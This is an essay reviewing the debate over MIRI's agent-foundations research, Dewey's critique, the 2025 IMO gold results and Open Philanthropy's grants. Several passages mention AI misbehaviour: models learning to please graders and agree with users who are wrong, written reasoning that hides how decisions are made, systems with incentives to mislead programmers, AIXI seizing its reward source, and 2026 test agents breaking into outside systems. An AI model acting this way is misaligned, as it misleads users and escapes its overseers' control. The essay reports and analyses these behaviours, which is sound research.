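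Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting for credit as forecasters, which Christiano measured in bits. The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two men had given to what actually happened. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. After a gold medal, someone who had trusted them equally could trust Yudkowsky twice as much. But Christiano agreed with a critic that imposing this rule would be unreasonable, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

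In July 2025 two companies announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The contest's coordinators graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model that used no tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs.

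Before the contest, Christiano had commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain when he would concede. He required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems, within the time limits and with only one final proof submitted for each. Yudkowsky's original condition, that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025, was slightly easier to satisfy. The July results met both conditions, so Yudkowsky won his one bit. A reader of Christiano's original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

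Neither company's system solved problem 6, which was the hardest by the rule Christiano had chosen.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little new ability. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, the five solved problems ranged from 5 to 25 and the sixth was rated 50. In May, Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI thought the main advance was in reliability, because the models had produced five complete proofs in one attempt each. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) considered the result more important because of how the companies achieved it. In 2024, Google's specialised systems needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages and took two to three days. A year later, general-purpose language models read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language.

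Christiano had said beforehand that the wager mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about how smoothly AI improves in fields where many people are working. Even so, he expected that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. In 2025 he put public progress in AI mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The wager is therefore modest evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but it does not settle whether safe AI needs a theory of ideal agents.

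### The hard part of the problem

Soares argued in 2022 that most research plans at the time neglected a hard part of alignment. He expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", when they become generally capable and their abilities suddenly extend to many new kinds of problem. He expects the properties that had kept them aligned to extend less well, and many will probably break. Shah and Yudkowsky had discussed this gap between capabilities and alignment in November 2021, in the conversation MIRI lists as the last of the series.

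In a related essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that working out how to aim an advanced system at anything in particular seemed harder to him than deciding what to aim it at. He said he did not think alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. A large part of his pessimism came from his impression that almost nobody was working on the obstacles he considered most central.

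A sharp left turn would be a serious problem for Dewey's preferred approach, because lessons from weaker systems might not apply after it. But Soares's argument is a forecast about how capabilities and alignment will develop, and only part of it can be tested against the record so far.

### HRAD's terms and today's systems

Dewey expected that early advanced AI would probably not be understandable in HRAD's terms. He gave HRAD about a 25% chance of applying, mostly because advanced AI might look very different from the machine learning of 2017. So far it has not looked very different, and the leading systems are still large neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Google trained its Olympiad model with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The model could explore several lines of reasoning at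 once. None of the methods that Luong and Lockhart describe depends on an account of an ideal agent.

Yudkowsky was partly right about what GPT-3 lacked. OpenAI's Olympiad model could reason for hours, and Noam Brown, one of its developers, thought this could be extended much further. Longer reasoning is the sort of dial Yudkowsky had in mind. But developers added it to language models by training them further, without a new theory of how an agent should reason.

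The growth of this ability also fits Ngo's view fairly well. He suggested in 2021 that a system might reason well for a few hours but lose track of its task over a week, because staying coherent for long is a separate skill that depends on training. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described progress from test problems that take the best humans about six seconds to ones that take one minute, then ten, and finally about 100 minutes at the Olympiad. At least in mathematics, systems got better at sustained reasoning in steps that researchers could observe.

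Dewey's expectation has therefore held up for existing systems. This is stronger evidence against HRAD as a blueprint for building AI than against HRAD as a way to make people less confused about agents. Some later system could work differently, though that possibility deserves less weight the longer deep learning leads.

### Training on human data and feedback

Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising than HRAD. In practical terms, this looks like a good judgement. Developers start with models that have learned from vast amounts of human writing, then train them on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. This turned text predictors like GPT-3 into assistants that usually do what their users ask. In 2021 Ngo also expected developers to produce a great deal of data that rewards AI for following human instructions.

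But Dewey specifically meant reasoning that people would approve of at every step. Much of today's reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for reaching a good result, and the reasoning this produces need not look human, even when the answer is correct. On the easiest Olympiad problem, the models wrote paragraphs of algebra to prove what Chen's solution covers in a sentence, and OpenAI's proofs had a strange, clipped style. Epoch AI did not think the style mattered much, since the logic was sound.

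Rewarding the written reasoning would not fully solve this. Dewey's argument depends on the reasoning that people approve of being what produces the decision, but a model could learn to write acceptable steps while reaching its decision in some other way.

Feedback can also teach a model to please whoever is grading it. Language models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with their users, sometimes even when the users are wrong, because people often like answers that agree with them. In such cases the ratings reward behavior the developers did not want.

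This is a problem for Christiano's argument that a system only has to start out roughly right. A model that optimizes for a high score may look roughly right for as long as its graders can judge its work. Christiano acknowledged that a mistake in the underlying framework could lead to bad outcomes, and a tendency to please graders might be one. Human feedback has been far more productive than HRAD, as Dewey expected, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to the kind of reasoning he hoped for.

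### Failures that researchers could learn from

Dewey also expected some failures to appear in early systems, where researchers who cared about alignment would notice them. One example is the tendency to agree with users, which researchers found in models they could still study and retrain. In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers also broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, and investigators published accounts of how it happened.

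This part of Dewey's forecast has held up well, since present systems fail in informative ways and researchers notice. But he also hoped that well-designed systems would recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before doing anything harmful. Mathematics provides a little encouraging evidence, as Wei said that OpenAI's model could recognise that it had no correct solution to problem 6. The break-ins show that agents are not reliably as cautious when they act in the world.

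Noticing a failure is also much easier than correcting its cause, as Soares warned in his 2017 reply to Dewey, and the record so far is compatible with that warning. In the same exchange, MIRI's side listed a system with incentives to mislead its programmers among the predictable failures, and researchers would find that kind of failure harder to notice.

If such failures show that more theory is required, it need not resemble HRAD. A theory of how networks learn from rewards would describe a real process rather than an ideal agent, and developers could test its predictions by varying the training. Such tests would come closer to the kind of evidence Ngo asked for in 2021.

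### What present systems can settle

MIRI replies that success with today's models provides little evidence about systems too capable for people to correct. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people will have to do certain dangerous things correctly on the first try, because a single mistake could kill everyone. He expects some clever methods to work on systems below human ability and fail on superintelligent ones. Soares's sharp left turn is one account of how that could happen.

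Experiments on present systems can show whether a method works now, whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it does, and whether an unwanted tendency grows with more training. They can also provide evidence against particular predictions. For example, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains, and Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against this.

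But no experiment on a system that people can correct will show directly what a system beyond their control would do. This limits Dewey's side as much as MIRI's, because human feedback can be useful today without being enough later. MIRI's position has the further weakness that a sufficiently sudden turn could follow almost any record, so good results can hardly count against it. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by tracking the same tendency through increasingly capable systems. Soares's forecast will become more plausible if alignment gets steadily worse as capabilities grow, and Dewey's will if alignment holds up through large gains in capability.

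## How commentators have judged Dewey's critique

People who look back on Dewey's critique tend to merge the questions of whether he was right about HRAD, whether he reasoned well, and whether Open Philanthropy funded the right work. The answers can differ, because someone can make a correct forecast for poor reasons, and a funder can sensibly pay for research that has only a 10% chance of helping.

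Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2021, published the most detailed criticism of Dewey in August 2026, as part of a history of alignment research. He objects much more to Dewey's reasoning and to Open Philanthropy's grants than to Dewey's forecast. Dewey does not appear to have published a later assessment. In 2017 he told MIRI's side that he was thinking more about their reply so that he could answer it well.

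### Whether HRAD mattered to the AI that people built

In a 2021 online discussion of Yudkowsky's pessimism, one alignment researcher complained that MIRI's study of ideal reasoning had achieved nothing big enough to justify its low opinion of everyone else's work. The researcher had mentored three people who wrongly believed they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute to alignment. The researcher later apologised for the tone and framing of these comments, but still considered the underlying issues important. A commenter defending Yudkowsky agreed that the agent foundations agenda "seemed not that important", but thought researchers often spend time on work that turns out not to matter much, and gave MIRI some credit for changing course.

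Bensinger replied for MIRI that, as he understood Yudkowsky, no alignment research, including MIRI's own, had made much difference relative to the size of the problem. So by 2021 MIRI's defenders were not claiming that HRAD had succeeded, but they still disagreed with their critics about whether anything else was doing better.

A commentator can share Dewey's doubts about HRAD without sharing his hopes for the alternatives. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, is very sceptical of abstract work on decision theory. It also expresses unease about relying on weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, because that plan depends on progress being slow and well coordinated.

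An early contributor to agent foundations, who came up with the main result behind a paper on Löbian cooperation, gave a similar verdict on the theory in a 2026 reply to Ngo. The paper concerns programs that can read each other's code and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they can prove that the other will cooperate too. The contributor doubted that agent foundations had much connection to aligning the AIs now being developed, and called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. This opinion deserves some weight because the contributor loves the subject and helped create it.

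Ngo accepts part of this. In *What just happened?* (2026), the second post in his history, he writes that people have come much closer to building artificial general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano had considered this possibility years earlier under the name "prosaic AGI". Ngo thinks events have vindicated the prediction, but not the research strategy that Christiano built on it.

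### The defence that HRAD ran out of time

In May 2025, *Modeling versus Implementation*, a post about the uses of agent foundations, described MIRI as having intended to build "glass-box" agents, whose workings people can inspect, based on Bayesian decision theory. David Manheim, Rice's co-author on the 2022 paper about the case for HRAD, called this description wrong. He compared MIRI's researchers to a student who takes high-school physics in the hope of building rockets one day, and who knows enough to see how much is still missing. Highly reliable agents were an eventual goal, he said, and the immediate task was to find out what the researchers did not understand. He pointed out that only two of the justifications in the 2022 paper involved building agents.

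According to Manheim, MIRI gave up largely because deconfusion was so slow and everyone had been so wrong about the basics. As developers built systems on language models, MIRI's researchers stopped believing that they could design reliable ones in time. On this account, nobody refuted HRAD. Manheim's account fits MIRI's explanation for parting with its agent foundations team in 2024 fairly well, but it fits the 2020 decision less well, because Soares did not mention language models when explaining that decision and thought the underlying theory might have been flawed.

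Dewey's 10% forecast assumed a mature theory, which MIRI never reached, so strictly speaking it remains untested. The slow progress that Manheim describes in his defence of HRAD is a separate reason for pessimism. People can, however, check Dewey's expectation that early advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning and be hard to understand in HRAD's terms, and Manheim does not dispute it.

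The same discussion covered how closely a theory has to match a real system to be useful. A commenter described four levels. At the first, researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm that an AI runs. At the second, the theorems are about an impractical algorithm that the real code closely follows. At the third, the theory only inspires the real system, which relies heavily on rules of thumb. At the fourth, the theory describes something like AIXI, which nobody could build, and researchers have to argue that real systems will share some of its properties. The post's author thought it unrealistic to expect better than the third or fourth level.

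This author thinks even the fourth level is useful. For example, the mathematics suggests that AIXI would probably seize control of whatever supplies its reward. A researcher can use such a model to see why an alignment plan might fail. Showing that a plan will work is much harder, because the model must then stay accurate as the system becomes vastly more intelligent.

This partly answers Dewey's point about the lack of precedents. But the post also notes that AIXI differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives a system learned behaviours but not necessarily a plan to maximise reward. The prediction about AIXI is a warning about real systems, but researchers still need to find out whether it applies to any of them.

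### Theory as a way to align neural networks

Ngo goes further and argues that theory could help with the systems that seemed to make HRAD irrelevant. He criticizes the idea of prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with known machine-learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. He thinks the phrase conflates two claims. Even if developers can build a system without understanding intelligence, they may not be able to align it without that understanding.

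In *What just happened?* Ngo traces this confusion to Christiano, who he suspects treated building an AI and aligning it as separate steps. In practice, developers apply alignment methods throughout training, so a method derived from a deeper theory could shape an otherwise ordinary neural network. Ngo says this is why he is now excited about agent foundations.

If Ngo is right, the success of deep learning does not make HRAD's questions useless, but a theory that answers them would have to apply to networks that nobody designed from first principles. He does not describe a method for doing this. His argument is a stronger reason to keep studying the subject than to think that more funding for it in 2017 would have helped.

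Some of his readers doubted that a suitable theory exists. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for anything like the theories of physics, and expected any attempt to rest on absurdly simple assumptions. Closer study of human intelligence seemed more relevant to this reader. Ngo answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing. A subject can look messy because it is messy or because nobody understands it yet, and it is hard to tell which at the time. Another reader added that very few people have tried to find such a theory, compared with the number who have worked on improving deep learning.

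Ngo's examples show that simple theories sometimes turn up where nobody expects them, but not how often, because he chose examples from fields where someone succeeded. He acknowledges that not every field has had such success. He also counts expected utility theory among the simple and powerful theories. In 2021 he had pressed Yudkowsky to name something it had predicted in advance.

Readers also disagreed about whether theory comes before practice. One cited the steam engine, which engineers built more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat, but accepted that Black was more of an experimenter than a modern theorist. If the comparison holds for AI, the useful theory may come from people who study working systems closely.

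But Dewey's main objection was that such a theory might not be useful, which did not depend on whether one could exist.

### Whether Dewey deferred to the wrong people

Ngo's most serious charge is that Dewey deferred to the taste of researchers who did not yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. He writes that Dewey's main "rationalization" for giving MIRI little money was that agent foundations had "not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would attract few new people to the field. Ngo sees the same fault in Karnofsky, who first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and dismissed them for years, partly because MIRI lacked impressive endorsements. MIRI had been right about the importance of the problem when prestigious researchers were not, and Ngo thinks a funder should have taken this as strong evidence that MIRI understood the subject.

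Ngo discloses that he now works on agent foundations and accepts that readers could see him as promoting his own field. He adds that he was fairly dismissive of the field for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only two years ago.

The words Ngo quotes are in Dewey's post, where Dewey said he was much more enthusiastic about funding other work because HRAD was weak at attracting people. But Ngo's summary leaves out most of Dewey's argument for doubting HRAD itself. Dewey's direct reasons for doubting that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI, and his case for learning to reason from humans, do not depend on HRAD's popularity. He did, however, rely partly on conversations with researchers when he judged how hard it would be to relate leading AI systems to HRAD's descriptions.

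Some of the people Dewey listened to were concerned about the risk. He called the assessment of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers probably the most important evidence about how researchers had received HRAD, and he relied on them partly because they understood why alignment mattered. They included Christiano, who had written papers on agent foundations. Dewey was also willing to discount a lack of expert support, as he did for MIRI's decision theory.

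A better objection is that some of these advisers were not independent. When Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Christiano and Amodei worked there and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Dewey's main alternative to HRAD came largely from Christiano. Wei Dai worried at the time that this alternative had simply received less scrutiny, and estimated that people had discussed MIRI's approach online at least ten times as much. None of this makes the advisers wrong, but Dewey had less independent support for his comparison than the number of reviewers suggests.

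### The grants

Ngo supports his case by comparing grants. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000, which he describes as largely a "participation grant" to compensate MIRI for its time. Max Tegmark had received twice as much for the Future of Life Institute the year before, and Stuart Russell received ten times as much for a new centre at Berkeley around the same time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million, so MIRI's share was less than 10%. Ngo concludes that Karnofsky matched the size of grants to conventional prestige, and that MIRI became a small niche in the field it had founded.

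Public records confirm the largest of these figures. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Ngo adds that, according to one press account, OpenAI had received only about $133 million in donations, far less than the $1 billion its founders had announced. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI ever received.

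But later in 2017, despite Dewey's ambivalence, his employer, Open Philanthropy, increased its support for MIRI in a grant that Nick Beckstead investigated. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to the fact that an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so a larger one was less likely to look like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

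Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but thought there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This is close to the reasoning Ngo says was missing, in which a funder backs projects that are unlikely to succeed because a few might prove enormously valuable. The decision also supports his complaint about prestige, because Open Philanthropy changed its mind largely on the strength of praise from someone machine-learning researchers admired.

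Open Philanthropy then recommended two more grants for general support, about $2.65 million over two years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. MIRI (2020) called the second grant its largest to date. About $1.46 million of that grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Together with money left from 2019, the grant brought Open Philanthropy's support to roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

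Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 total about $14.6 million, just under half of what OpenAI received in a single grant. Ngo is right that Open Philanthropy strongly favoured other organisations. But it did not keep MIRI at its 2017 size, and money alone cannot explain why MIRI became marginal. MIRI also stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. Ngo praises that decision as a sign of integrity, but it gave other researchers fewer reasons to adopt MIRI's ideas.

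Money spent on alignment earlier might have been worth more. Yudkowsky later called it a huge mistake not to have spent more on the field when it was "small and weird and unproven", and said later funding could not repair the damage. Ngo, who quotes this, is not sure which years Yudkowsky meant.

### The costs of the alternative

Ngo's second post suggests another problem with the funding decision. Dewey did not discuss whether the research directions he compared would also speed up AI development. Ngo thinks training on human feedback, which Christiano and others pursued as a step towards safer systems, did a great deal to accelerate the race between AI companies.

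Christiano disputes how much difference training on human feedback made. He has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies by citing OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained on human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a model with 175 billion parameters trained on examples. One researcher cautioned that this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to satisfy the same kind of raters.

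Ngo may be right about the acceleration, but he says he is not confident that it has been bad for the world. It is also unclear whether HRAD would have avoided the problem. A reader asked him what insight from agent foundations could help with alignment without also making AI more capable. Ngo has some intuitions about why theory favours alignment, but in reply to a similar challenge he acknowledged a deep gap he still has to bridge.

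### What MIRI might have done with more money

Dai, who had questioned Dewey's comparison in 2017, thought Ngo's history was too hard on Karnofsky and too easy on MIRI. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include only one philosopher. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, Dai argued, it would have been paying for an attempt to carry out that plan.

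Dai argued against MIRI's plan to have a small team build Friendly AI in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In his view, the team would have had to rely on its own untested answers to deep questions in ethics, and could easily have missed hidden safety problems. Even if alignment had turned out to be easy, the team could never have been justifiably confident of that, so switching the system on would have been reckless. A careful team would have refused to do it, which would have made the project pointless. Success would also have given a few people enormous power without the public's consent. Dai adds that MIRI's example predictably encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to enter the race.

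Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that listing the plan's faults was not enough, because its supporters already thought it a very bad plan, but better than the others. He also doubted that MIRI's wish to build AI, as opposed to its public warnings that such AI was possible, had done much to start the race. Other commenters questioned whether the plan was still MIRI's by 2016. One who had spent years around its researchers remembered them aiming to make technical progress, build a public research field and help decision-makers think more clearly. Dai based his claim about 2016 on MIRI's earlier statements, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former MIRI researcher's report that MIRI had tried to recruit people for a serious push towards advanced AI.

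Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016, but his main answer was that the plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve agent foundations, which is much safer than spending large sums on systems that nobody understands. If MIRI could not complete that step, it would not go on to build anything dangerous. MIRI's leaders did later stop when their research was not working, which supports Ngo's answer, but most of Dai's objections are about what would have happened if MIRI had succeeded.

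Dewey was asking whether HRAD would do much good, and showing that a plan fails gracefully shows only that it does little harm. More money for MIRI would not necessarily have gone to HRAD, because Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support and from 2017 MIRI put much of its effort into finding an alternative to gradient descent. A larger grant in 2017 would probably have paid for more of that work, which MIRI gave up on in 2020.
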